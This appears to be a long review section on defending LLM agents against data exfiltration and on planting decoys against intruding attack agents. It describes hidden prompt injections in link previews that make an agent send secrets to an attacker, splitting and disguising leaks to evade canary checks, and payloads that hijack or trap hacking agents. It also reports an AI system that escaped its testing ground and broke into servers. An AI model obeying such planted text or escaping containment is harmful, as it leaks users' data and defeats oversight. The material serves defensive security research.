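*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, February 2026) compared allowlists with other defences. The researchers studied agents that automatically preview a web page when a link appears in the conversation. The preview can include text that the user never sees, such as the page's description for search engines. The researchers hid instructions in the previews, put a secret in the agent's context and asked the agent to summarise the page.

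The agent sent data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%). In 95% of the successful attacks, its final answer looked harmless, so a check of the answer alone would have missed them. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's server.

In half of the runs, the instructions told the agent to split the secret across several requests. This reduced single-request leakage, the share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data, by 73%, from 0.967 to 0.263. A filter that inspects each request separately therefore has less to recognise, but the attacker can put the pieces back together, so the drop doesn't mean that the attacker received 73% less data.

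Splitting the secret also made the attack less reliable. Across the configurations, at least one request reached the attacker in about 77% of runs with splitting and 99% of runs without it. The study reports a larger fall, of 84%, in leakage within the first three requests, but that figure is inconsistent with the measure's definition. Any run that leaks in the first request also leaks within the first three, so the three-request score can't be lower than the single-request score.

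The researchers then tested each defence in 30 runs of the simplest attack, without splitting:

| Defence | Runs in which data reached the attacker |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| System prompt with a rule against following web content | 66.7% |
| Tags and system prompt together | 56.7% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 0% |
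| Filter for words such as "password" | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text, such as keys | 0% |

The allowlist gives the clearest result, because the model tried to send the secret in all 30 runs and the software blocked every attempt. The two filters that inspect content are harder to judge. The model tried to send the secret in only 23.3% of runs with one and in none with the other, although a filter that acts on a finished request should not affect how often the model writes one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model changed or avoided the suspicious text, but they do not show why a filter would cause this.

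The study used one small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with a minimal system prompt, so its success rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The allowlist's advantage should carry over better, because the block doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But the attacker's domain in this test was obviously not on the list. A real attacker might use a compromised website or an approved site that redirects elsewhere. Lan and colleagues therefore recommend following redirects to their final destination and looking for patterns across several requests. They also suggest tracking which actions depend on untrusted text, as the label-based systems do.

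Some products now block outgoing connections by default. One is OpenAI's hosted shell tool, which lets a model run commands in a container. An administrator must first approve a list of domains, and the developer must then enable access for each container and can narrow the list further. OpenAI warns developers not to include domains that attackers could use to receive stolen data. This warning applies to many sites where anyone can open an account and accept uploads.

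OpenAI's *Agent internet access* also advises Codex users to allow only the types of request they need. Allowing only requests that read pages would prevent uploads, but the agent could still send out stolen text by including it in a web address it requests.

An allowlist works better for a programming agent that downloads packages from a few known sites than for the booking assistant, which has to visit clinics nobody has listed in advance. The developer could split the assistant's job so that one component searches the open web without the health record and another holds the record but can contact only the clinic the user has chosen. That clinic would receive whatever the second component sent, so the minimiser would still have to decide which parts of the record to include.

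## Decoy credentials in an agent's own context

If a broker holds the real payment key, the developer can put a fake one in the model's context as a honeytoken and watch for it in outgoing messages. Security teams used decoys like this long before language models, and their experience covers many of the ways decoys fail.

### From fake patients to canary words

The word "honeytoken" dates from February 2003. In *HoneyTokens*, Spitzner (2003) forwarded a message in which Augusto Paes de Barros used the word for information that should never cross a network, so seeing it there means something is wrong. Security teams already had honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate use.

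Symantec (2003) published a fuller account later that year. In its main example, a hospital adds a fake patient named John F. Kennedy to its database, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping. In another example, a company plants emails containing fake logins in its executives' mailboxes. If each mailbox holds a different login, an attempt to use one shows which mailbox someone has been reading. The article warns that an alarm can have an innocent cause, such as a confused employee.

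*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes using decoys to detect the theft of password files. A website normally stores a scrambled version of each user's password, and a thief who copies the file can often recover the originals by guessing. Under the proposal, the website stores *k* passwords for each user, only one of them real. A separate server, the honeychecker, stores the position of the real password in the list but not the password itself. If somebody logs in with a decoy, the honeychecker raises an alarm.

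They call a method of making decoys ε-flat if ε is the best chance any thief has of picking the real password. The lowest possible value is 1/*k*. With their recommended *k* of 20, a thief who recovers the whole list and tries one password has a 5% chance of getting in and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, if nothing distinguishes the real password from the decoys.

Decoys were first used in language-model prompts as canary words. *Rebuff* (Pienaar and Anver, 2023) describes an open-source tool that puts a random string at the start of a developer's prompt and searches the model's answer for it. The string should never appear in an answer, so a match suggests someone has got the model to reveal its prompt.

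Researchers also use canaries to measure leaks. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) put fake passwords and keys where real ones would be in an agent's working files, then searched nine output channels for them. Each fake ends in six random characters, which allow about 2.2 billion combinations, so a match identifies the task that leaked it. Each one also begins with the word "CANARY", which may be good enough for a test but would let a thief recognise the fake immediately.

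### Leaks that leave the canary behind

A canary word works only if the model copies it along with the secret. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested Rebuff and a similar tool, Vigil, on a document assistant running GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 11,000 prompts, of 11 types, known to extract the assistant's instructions. Vigil's canary check caught none of them, and Rebuff's caught at most 1% of any type. The model revealed its instructions but left out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suggest that it did not treat the canary as part of its instructions. The punctuation around Vigil's canary also resembled the marks around comments in code.

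They then added a line to Rebuff's prompt that described the canary as a secret, to be included only if a user asked for the instructions. Detection rose to an average of 72%, ranging from 41% to 94% depending on the type of attack. A fake payment key may work better than a random string because an attacker's request for payment keys would also cover the decoy.

An attacker can also tell the model to disguise its output. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for assistants that search a private document collection before they answer. Its system, CanaryRAG, inserts canary strings into every retrieved passage. It holds back each piece of the answer until it has checked the next piece, because a canary could be split across the two, and it stops the answer if it finds one.

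CanaryRAG also runs each request a second time, with an added instruction to print the canaries. An ordinary question does not interfere with that instruction, so if the canaries don't appear, the request probably contains an order to suppress or disguise them. On a medical assistant running Llama 3.1 8B, the simple check caught 98.2% of ordinary attacks. It caught only 23.4% of attacks that disguised the output and delayed the theft until the end of a harmless answer, but adding the second run raised this to 95.6%. CanaryRAG raised false alarms on at most 0.15% of ordinary questions and needed about 1.9 times as much computation.

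Xie and colleagues designed CanaryRAG to stop wholesale copying of a document collection and do not claim it protects individual facts. For example, an answer that mentions only the user's pregnancy would contain no canary.

### A prototype with decoy keys

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, combined decoy credentials with two other detectors. In the booking example, their prototype would work like this:

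1. The software that runs the assistant's tools holds the real payment key.
2. A generator writes several fake keys in the same format, and the software inserts them into the model's context.
3. The white paragraph in the patient review asks for the payment key. As the model processes this text, a probe examines its internal activity for signs that it is about to disclose a credential. If the probe finds them, the software can stop the model before it writes anything.
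4. If the model does reply, a detector searches the reply for the fake keys.
5. Another monitor estimates how much the reply reveals about the secrets and adds this to a running total for the conversation.

The attacker may know that all these defences exist, but not which keys are fake, what the alarm thresholds are or how the probe weights the signals it detects.

Decoys made from a fixed template can be recognised by their prefix, length or checksum. The prototype's generator instead uses real credentials to count, for each format, how often each character follows each other character, then draws new strings with similar frequencies. Separate code would have to supply any checksum, because a checksum depends on the whole string and these counts cover only neighbouring characters.

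Thieves will see the decoys, which could therefore reveal something about the real keys behind the counts. To limit this, Chauhan and Revankar add random noise to the counts, which gives them a property called differential privacy. Let *D* and *D*′ be two collections of credentials that differ in one credential, and let *M* be the noisy counting process. For any set *S* of possible results:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

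Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the flatness of honeywords. With ε = 0.1, one credential can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.11. Somebody who studies the counts, or decoys made from them, therefore learns very little about any one credential.

The guarantee does not stop the model from leaking a real key from its context or make the decoys hard to recognise. A smaller ε can even make the decoys less realistic, because it adds more noise to the counts, and noisier counts describe real keys less accurately. Chauhan and Revankar list five kinds of test for telling decoys from real credentials, including a neural network trained for the purpose, but report no scores.

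The prototype sets the alarm threshold for the detector in step 4 by split conformal calibration, which uses the detector's scores on harmless outputs. For example, with 999 harmless outputs and a target of 1% false alarms, the threshold would be the 990th lowest score. A new harmless output then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, as long as it comes from the same mix of tasks. The method does not limit the rate of missed leaks.

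The decoy detector had perfect precision and recall, with and without calibration. Calibration raised coverage, the share of outputs within the calibrated limit, from 98.4% to 99.8%, against a target of 99%. The paper calls its scenario set small but does not give the number of scenarios. Perfect scores are also easy to achieve when the model leaks exact copies of the decoy, since a text search always finds them and a random string almost never appears in a reply by chance.

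### The chance of catching a thief

Suppose the context contains *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and a thief who cannot tell them apart takes one at random. Let β be the miss rate, the chance that the detector overlooks a decoy that has leaked. Leaving false alarms aside, Chauhan and Revankar give the chance of detection as:

Pr(detection) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

The fraction is the chance that the thief picks a decoy, and 1 − β is the chance that the detector then detects it. With two real credentials, eight decoys and a miss rate of 5%, this gives 8/10 × 0.95 = 0.76. Adding decoys brings diminishing returns. Reaching 0.90 would take 36 decoys, and the result can't exceed 0.95 however many are added.

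The calculation depends on the thief choosing blindly. The table shows what happens to the same ten strings if the thief chooses differently.

| What the thief does | Chance of taking a decoy | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one string at random | 80% | 76% |
| Rules out six decoys, then takes one of the other four strings | 50% | 47.5% |
| Recognises a real credential and takes only that | 0% | 0% |
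| Takes all ten strings | 100% | At least 95% |

An attacker can tell a real credential from a decoy without examining its characters. If the context contains the line "use this key to pay the clinic", the attacker can inject a prompt that asks for the key that pays the clinic. Chauhan and Revankar treat such a label as a deployment error outside their model, but an agent that chooses its own credentials needs some indication of which one to use.

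A thief who takes every credential also takes all eight decoys, but this may not make detection more likely. If one disguise hides every string in the message, the chance of detection stays at 95%. It would be close to 100% if the detector had an independent chance to notice each decoy. Even when the detector notices the theft, the thief gets both real credentials unless the software stops the message.

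The prototype keeps the real credentials with the tool software, so *m* is zero and every key the thief can take is a decoy. The formula then reduces to 1 − β. The decoys no longer have to divert the thief from real keys, so they serve to reveal that somebody has manipulated the agent.

An attacker can raise the detector's miss rate by having the model encode, paraphrase or split the key.

### Signs of a leak inside the model

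The prototype's probe tries to get around disguises by examining the model before it writes. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. If the credential comes before the hostile request in the context, the request cannot affect the credential's activations, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the text before it. The probe therefore cannot detect the request by reading the credential's activations.

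The probe therefore reads positions at the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both the key and the request. It takes activations from roughly the last quarter of the layers and measures how far they lie from those for 500 harmless prompts. For one layer, with *z*ᵢ as the *i*th activation value, μᵢ and σᵢ² as its mean and variance on harmless prompts, and λ as a small constant, the distance is:

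distance = √( Σᵢ (*z*ᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + λ) )

A small neural network combines the distances from all the layers into a single alarm score.

Chauhan and Revankar report that the probe had an F1 of 0.990 on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts. The best detector that read the model's output had an F1 of 0.79 and a false-alarm rate of 9%. The probe also remained accurate when the attacks used disguises absent from its training data, while the detectors that read text did worse.

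The probe learned to separate harmless prompts from prompts that ask for credentials, so it may partly recognise the request, and a high score does not prove that it detects the use of a credential. Chauhan and Revankar say they disabled the most important layers to see how this changed the model's output, but they give no figures. They had not tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The probe also needs access to activations, which companies that sell access to closed models do not usually provide.

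The next table gives results for the combined prototype on prompts from four public collections of prompt injections. The researchers left out the prompts they had used to train the probe and measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. The paper lists four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and some unnamed closed ones, but does not break these results down by model.

| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | Added time |
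|---|---|---|---|
| Search for decoys in the output | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Decoy search and incoming filter | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Prototype without the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The 30% in the top row is a better guide to what decoys can do alone than the perfect scores on the small scenario set. Most of the full prototype's success came from the probe. A false-alarm rate of 1.8% would interrupt about 18 of every 1,000 legitimate requests, which could annoy the user of an assistant that handles many requests.

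The 71% for the prototype without the probe is hard to explain. That version adds the running leakage score, which is designed for long conversations, but these attacks were single-turn. Calibration may have helped the detector catch altered decoys that a plain search missed, but the paper does not report whether it did.

### Secrets that leak a little at a time

An attacker who extracts one character of a key per turn never makes the model print a whole decoy. The running score is meant for this case. At each turn, a trained model compares the reply with 17 possible sets of secrets, of which one is real and 16 are substitutes. If it gives the real set a probability *p*, the score for that turn in bits is:

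score = log₂(17*p*)

A reply that gives no clue leaves *p* at 1/17 and scores zero. A reply that points clearly to the real set brings *p* close to 1 and scores about 4.09 bits, the maximum. The software adds up the scores, starts removing suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of a budget, and blocks the reply at 100%. With a budget of 10 bits, blocking takes at least three turns, however much each reply reveals. One reply could leak a whole key, so the prototype relies on the other detectors to catch it. The score can also underestimate a leak, so the budget is not a guaranteed limit.

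Chauhan and Revankar tested the running score on 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations, each containing four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. With a 10-bit budget, the score detected 90% of the conversations, at turn 9 on average, and blocked nothing by mistake. Decoys alone detected 6%, and Llama Guard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, detected 12%. They do not name the model that took part in the conversations.

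With only 50 conversations, a 90% result is compatible with a true rate of about 79% to 96%. The bigger uncertainty is that the researchers wrote the test themselves, so real attackers may behave differently. In most of the missed conversations, the attacker acted early and the conversation ended before the total score reached the threshold. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation.

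### Making decoys believable

Juels and Rivest explain how a well-informed thief would choose among passwords. Let *U*(*x*) be the probability that a user picks the password *x*, and *G*(*x*) the probability that the decoy generator produces it. The thief tries the password with the highest ratio:

*R*(*x*) = *U*(*x*)/*G*(*x*)

Their example is "NewtonSaid:F=ma", which a physicist might well choose but a generator would almost never produce. Su, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *An Information-theoretic Security Analysis of Honeyword*, found that a generator may need to learn from millions of real passwords, often tens of millions, to imitate them closely. Language models may reduce this need because they have already been trained on a great deal of human text. Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, had GPT-3.5 write the decoys, and an automated attack picked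 out the real password 15.15% of the time, compared with 29.29% for the methods that Juels and Rivest used.

Software usually generates API keys at random, so their characters should be easier to imitate than those of a password. The greater risk is that a key contains other information, such as which account it belongs to. Tal Be'ery worked out how to read the account from a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, 2024) describes how Truffle Security then used this method to identify the accounts behind the AWS decoys from canarytokens.org, a free service. Anyone who knew those accounts could recognise the decoys without using them and setting off the alarm. The paid and self-hosted versions offered by Thinkst, the company behind the service, do not have this weakness.

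The text around a decoy key can also reveal that it is fake. *PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) presents a system of the same name that fills decoys with details of the organisation that plants them. A fake AWS key for a payments company, for example, comes with the company's abbreviation, the name of one of its services and its usual cloud region, instead of the generic administrator account and "example.com" that a template might use. This makes sense for decoys in an agent's context, because a model can compare the text around a key with everything else it has seen in the session.

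The evidence for PHANTOM is weak, however. Weinberg generated 32 decoys with PHANTOM and 32 from templates, covering eight types of credential and four invented organisations. PHANTOM's decoys scored 0.778 for believability on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.576 for the template decoys. Weinberg also reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no people took part. A set of rules calculated these figures, mainly from whether a decoy contained the organisation's details, which PHANTOM inserts by design. The scanners used to detect the decoys were also simulated.

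PHANTOM may also get formats wrong. Its published procedure generates AWS key identifiers with 21 characters, and its validity check requires 21, but Amazon's identifiers normally have 20. A thief could then discard those decoys with an ordinary format checker, whatever company names surround them.

Even perfect decoys can fail if they change more often than the real credential. Juels and Rivest describe an intersection attack, in which a thief steals two password lists for the same user, each with different decoys, and identifies the real password because it is the only one on both lists. An assistant that kept a real key in its context but received new decoys each session would have the same weakness. The developer could avoid this by replacing the decoys only when the real key changes.

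### After the alarm

Chauhan and Revankar's prototype searches the text of the model's replies but not the arguments that the model passes to tools, which they call a severe blind spot. It would be crucial for the booking assistant, because the white paragraph tells the assistant to send the data in an email or a web request, and both are tool calls. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the same checks to tool arguments before the software carries out the call. In AgentShield, Rassul and Rashid combine planted credentials, fake tools that no honest task needs, and a list of permitted values for the arguments of real tools.

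A separate alarm can go off when somebody uses the decoy key. It works even if the thief disguised the key on the way out, because the thief has to restore the original string before trying it. But this alarm comes later, since Amazon's logging can delay the alert by 2 to 30 minutes after the thief tries the key, according to Thinkst Canary's *How do I create an AWS API Key Canarytoken*. The thief might also wait weeks before trying it, or never try it.

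After an alarm, the user can replace a stolen payment key, but she cannot make her pregnancy private again. An output check can prevent the leak only if the message contains a decoy and the check finishes before the message is sent.

The user could add fake private facts to the context, much as the hospital invented a patient. A false medical condition would be dangerous, because the assistant might pass it to the physiotherapist. An invented contact with a monitored email address would be safer. A message to that address would probably mean that somebody had copied the address book, though the assistant might have written to the contact by mistake.

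Attackers can also set off alarms on purpose. Juels and Rivest warn that if a site resets every password when someone submits a decoy, anyone who can guess a decoy can disrupt the site. Similarly, a hostile web page could make the booking assistant print a decoy just to shut the assistant down. The response should therefore depend on the evidence. A decoy in a blocked reply might justify ending the session and discarding the page, whereas an attempt to use the decoy from an unknown computer would justify replacing the real keys.

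## Cloaks, honeytokens and traps against intruding agents

The clinic in the booking example keeps the patient's record on its own server, and a criminal's LLM agent may try to break in and copy it. The clinic controls the files, web pages and login messages that this agent reads, so it benefits from the same tendency to believe or obey text from strangers that endangers the patient's assistant.

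Intruding agents already exist. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reported that an OpenAI system escaped its testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTEX, an open-source attack framework released in July 2026, which criminals and spies were using by late August.

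Ayzenshteyn and colleagues presented CHeaT, their defence against such agents, at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025.

### A game in which the defender moves first

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues describe the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds. Let *X* be all the text an intruder could find on the network, including filenames, logs, settings, web pages and login banners. The game then runs as follows:

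1. The defender writes payloads, which are strings meant to mislead a language model, and plants them in old or new files. This turns *X* into *X*′.
2. The agent runs a tool *t*, such as a network scan, and receives Collect(*t*), which is some part of *X*′.
3. The agent's model summarises the result, adds it to its notes and decides whether to explore further or attack.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has full control of one machine or makes no more progress.

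The defender aims for one of three outcomes. **Stop** means the agent abandons or fails every attempt. **Delay** means the agent loses enough time for security staff to respond. **Detect** means the defender gets clear evidence of an intruder and, ideally, learns that it is an LLM.

Moving first helps the defender, who knows which text is false when the agent does not. But the defender has to choose the payloads without knowing which model will read them, and the payloads must not break software or confuse staff. Defenders therefore put them in places such as HTML comments, unused settings and fake logs. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' tool can list and remove everything it has planted.

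The paper uses its game model descriptively and does not calculate the best defence. The techniques came from brainstorming about known weaknesses and from trials on GPT-4o. In the model, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also assume that no human steps in when the agent gets stuck. They argue that forcing a person to take over is already a success, because the attacker then loses the speed that made an agent attractive.

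### Seven weaknesses

The techniques exploit seven weaknesses that the paper attributes to LLM agents:

1. **Training bias.** Models favour things that appear often in their training text, such as famous security flaws and accounts named "admin".
2. **Reliance on untrusted input.** An agent learns about a network from what it finds there, and tends to accept it as true.
3. **Limited memory.** Important details get lost among irrelevant ones.
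4. **Search behaviour.** An agent often follows one lead to the end before it tries another.
5. **Hallucination.** A model that expects to find something may invent it.
6. **Special characters.** Invisible or rare characters can change how a model reads a string.
7. **Safety training.** Some text can make a model refuse to continue.

A larger context window does not necessarily fix the memory problem. PentestGPT, one of the attack tools in the study, keeps a written list of possible tasks. The researchers gave it one obviously valuable task, logging in with verified credentials, and then added irrelevant ones. It chose the right task 100% of the time at first, but only around 20% of the time once the list reached 10,000 tokens. The four models had context windows of 128,000 to 2 million tokens, so the right task was always within the context window.

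### Fifteen techniques in three groups

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues refer to six strategies in their abstract. In the body, they call these tactics and group them into three broader strategies: cloak, honey and trap.

| Strategy | Tactic | Techniques | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloak | Mislead perception | Plant false beliefs; distort how text reads | Stop or delay |
| Cloak | Divert attention | Give false version numbers; lay trails away from the target | Stop or delay |
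| Honey | Specialised lures | Offer bait a skilled person would avoid; plant strings that people and models copy differently | Detect |
| Trap | Model corruption | Flood the agent with false leads; slow it with huge outputs; send it in circles; use rare tokens that garble its output | Stop or delay |
| Trap | Role manipulation | Trigger a safety refusal; replace the agent's instructions | Stop |
| Trap | Forced code execution | Run code on the attacker's machine; set off an alarm on the defended machine; waste computing time | Stop, delay or detect |

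There are thus four cloak techniques, two honey techniques and nine trap techniques. Eleven of the 15 use misinformation, and only one, replacing the agent's instructions, requires a prompt injection.

### A notice, a web address and a circular trail

To cloak its records server, the clinic could add a line to an old log stating that an update had fixed all known vulnerabilities. An attacker would then have little reason to spend time there. In the researchers' trials, a line like this made the model drop its planned vulnerability checks. The model also continued to use such claims in later steps, even when they appeared in an odd place, such as a web page's code. The wording needs care, because a notice calling the server an empty test machine might also deter an agent, but an employee could believe it and delete the records.

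The clinic could make a honeytoken that distinguishes models from people by using characters that people cannot see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has a block of "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) explains that almost no font displays them, but several leading models read them as normal text. The clinic could plant the address of a fake page, ending in "/records", and add "_llm" in tag characters. A person who types the address as it appears on the screen requests "/records". A model may write out the hidden letters and request "/records_llm", so the clinic could use the server's log to tell which kind of visitor followed the address.

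Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested the principle on a password from a hacking exercise. They inserted special characters at 1 to 20 random positions, had a person copy the password from a text editor, and counted a model as detected if its copy differed from the person's. Some characters worked consistently on all four models. But *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) studies the same sort of invisible text for attacking assistants through web pages and emails, so model developers have a reason to filter it out. Filtering would also disable this kind of honeytoken.

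A newer method uses an intruding agent's writing to identify the model behind it. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that release fake credentials only after the visitor writes some text, such as a record of a software change. A classifier compares the text with samples from known models. Some services also request the model's name when the visitor connects. Together, the text and the stated name identified the right model out of 15 candidates in 90% to 92% of cases. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the writing still helped to identify them. The accuracy figure applies only if the intruder uses one of the 15 models, and the classifier does not distinguish models from people.

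To set a trap, the clinic could place three files on the server. Each file gives the next as the location of a password, and the third leads back to the first, but there is no password. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo recognised a loop like this but followed it again to "double check". PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, began to invent hidden files after three rounds and hidden credentials after eight.

Over 20 trials, PentestGPT also consistently followed a chain of 250 nested folders with enticing names to the bottom. In another test, a lure led it to list more than 2,000 files. The list stayed in its history and made every later step about 60 times slower.

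### Code on the attacker's machine

One technique leads the agent to run the defender's code on the attacker's computer, which could give the defender access to it. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues achieved this with all three attack tools they tested. Mantis, presented in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), also uses decoys to strike back at attacking agents. The decoy in *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) persuaded the agent to hand over its own API key in 18.8% of runs.

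Entering an attacker's computer is usually called hacking back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids private parties from doing this, according to the prevailing reading of US law given in Aspen Digital's *so you want to hack back*. Lawfare notes that people now also use the term when defenders only change their own networks to make an attack harder, which is what most of CHeaT's techniques do. Decoys that report a thief's location fall in a "grayer area", according to John Carlin, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*. A decoy that causes damage looks more like hacking back.

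US policy has begun to change. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) describes a memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August 2026. The planned programme would let vetted companies, under government control, hack foreign criminal networks. ComplexDiscovery's *A program not yet publicly operational* (2026) reported that month that the programme had not publicly started and that its legal basis was unsettled. A clinic acting alone would not have this authority.

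Counterattacks are ethically difficult because they can damage the wrong computer. Aspen Digital warns of harm to connected systems that played no part in the attack, and of escalation if the attacker retaliates. In the Hugging Face case, a counterattack might have hit a laboratory's test systems. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues discuss the risk of attackers misusing their techniques, but not whether a defender may lawfully enter an attacker's machine. Before publishing, they warned Meta, Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute about the rare tokens that garble the output of those organisations' models.

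### How well each technique worked

The first experiment tested what happens when an agent reads a single payload. The researchers wrote 249 payloads and placed each in 17 kinds of text that intruders commonly encounter, for a total of 4,233 test items. They tried these on PentestGPT, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, which all divide an attack among several model instances. On average, the payloads worked 55% of the time with GPT-4o, 62% with Llama 3.1 70B, 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 68% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

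These rates do not measure how many attacks failed. A misinformation payload counted as successful once the false statement entered the agent's notes, whether or not the agent later acted on it. Another language model judged the results.

Flooding the agent with false leads worked best. Techniques that make an agent run code worked 75% of the time on GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the planted commands in 44% of cases.

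An attacker can also use defences against prompt injection, such as the marker tags used in spotlighting. The researchers tested these defences on GPT-4o against some of their strongest payloads, both as plain text and wrapped in a prompt injection. The table shows how often the payloads worked.

| Technique | Plain text | Plain text, with markers | Prompt injection | Prompt injection, with markers |
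|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood with false leads | 83.2% | 100% | 57.6% | 90.1% |
| Distort how text reads | 72.2% | 69.2% | 79.2% | 39.6% |
| Slow the model | 69.2% | 52.7% | 72.7% | 59.1% |
| Trigger a safety refusal | 32.6% | 25.6% | 70.7% | 44.0% |
| Replace the instructions | – | – | 74.1% | 68.1% |

Markers weakened most of the techniques but made flooding more effective, possibly because they drew attention to the false leads. They are also poorly suited to countering misinformation, because a false statement about a server contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

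### The 11 test machines

The second experiment tested whole attacks. Team bi0s, a group that designs hacking competitions, supplied 11 deliberately vulnerable machines. PentestGPT, running on GPT-4o, attacked each machine three times undefended and three times with ten payloads planted on it. The researchers drew the payloads at random from the combinations of technique and location that had worked best in the first experiment. Two certified security testers supervised the runs.

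The agent did not find a way into the defended machines in any of the 33 runs, hence the 100% protection rate. It found a way into the undefended machines in 19 of 33 runs, so the payloads clearly made a difference to this agent.

The 100% figure is less impressive for the machines that the agent could not take over anyway. Without a defence, it succeeded at least once at every stage, from finding an entry point to gaining full control, on only five of the 11 machines. It never found an entry point on three others, including both of the hard ones.

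The experiment also compared a defended machine with one that had no added protection, so it cannot show what the payloads would add to ordinary measures such as fixing the vulnerabilities. *Optional Traps* (2026) examines that question.

### Attackers who know about the payloads

Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then gave PentestGPT several ways to recognise payloads. They trained some of these on 2,000 examples, half of them harmless, and tested them all on reworded versions of the same examples. The results below are for GPT-4o.

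| Attacker's countermeasure | Harmless text wrongly rejected | Payloads that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.9% |
| Relevant excerpts from the CHeaT paper | 8.8% | 78.1% |
| Similar payloads shown as examples | 8.1% | 74.0% |
| Simple text classifier | 5.8% | 70.4% |
| Classifier built on a language model | 66.1% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 94.1% | 1.0% |
| Optimised protective prefix | 99.0% | 0.4% |
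| GPT-4o fine-tuned to spot payloads | 49.2% | 10.7% |
| Majority vote of the detectors | 25.1% | 14.2% |

Countermeasures that caught nearly all payloads also rejected most harmless text, and those that rejected little harmless text missed most payloads. The researchers conclude that an agent in a network full of decoys must either accept some false information or reject so much information that it cannot work.

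They add that small chances accumulate. If each payload works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* payloads works is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For the majority vote, *p* is 0.142, so an agent that meets ten payloads has a 78% chance of falling for at least one if the payloads are independent. They may not be, since an agent that recognises one may become more suspicious of the next. Falling for a payload may mean only that the agent writes a false statement in its notes.

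The argument about suspicion is also incomplete, because the researchers did not test these warned attackers against the 11 machines. An agent that ignores a quarter of the real clues might still break in, especially if it can try many times. The trade-off was milder for some other models. With a warning in its system prompt, Llama 3.1 70B rejected 29% of harmless text, and 21% of the payloads still worked.

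Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested three reasoning models against well-known open-source honeypots and found a result much more favourable to attackers. Without guidance, the agents identified 19% of the honeypots. When the prompt explained the known signs of a honeypot, they identified 97% and mistook the real service for a fake in only 0.7% of cases. Both groups of agents could see the signs, but only the informed group read them as deception. These honeypots have published signatures, so they are easier to recognise than a sentence written for one clinic's log.

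*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studied attackers that skip machines they suspect are honeypots. This could help defenders, since such attackers might also skip a real server that looks like a honeypot.

### Results on newer models

The CHeaT experiments are now dated, since they used models from 2024. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected the seven weaknesses to persist because they attributed them to how language models work. They also released the test machines, and *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) gives instructions for repeating the main experiments.

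Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication in *AgentSnare*. They adapted 13 of CHeaT's 15 techniques, leaving out circular trails and rare tokens, and planted all 13 in 15 vulnerable web applications. A newer version of PentestGPT attacked each application three times with each of four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded on 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application. With the planted text, they again succeeded on 29, with the same count for each model.

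The agents did not act on eight of the 13 texts. Each of the other five added one or two steps to their work. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found three reasons for this in the agents' logs. Six texts had nothing to do with the flaw the agent was investigating, so it ignored them. Five made claims that it could easily check and reject. In the other two cases, the agent was not fooled by the special characters and continued with an attack it had already confirmed.

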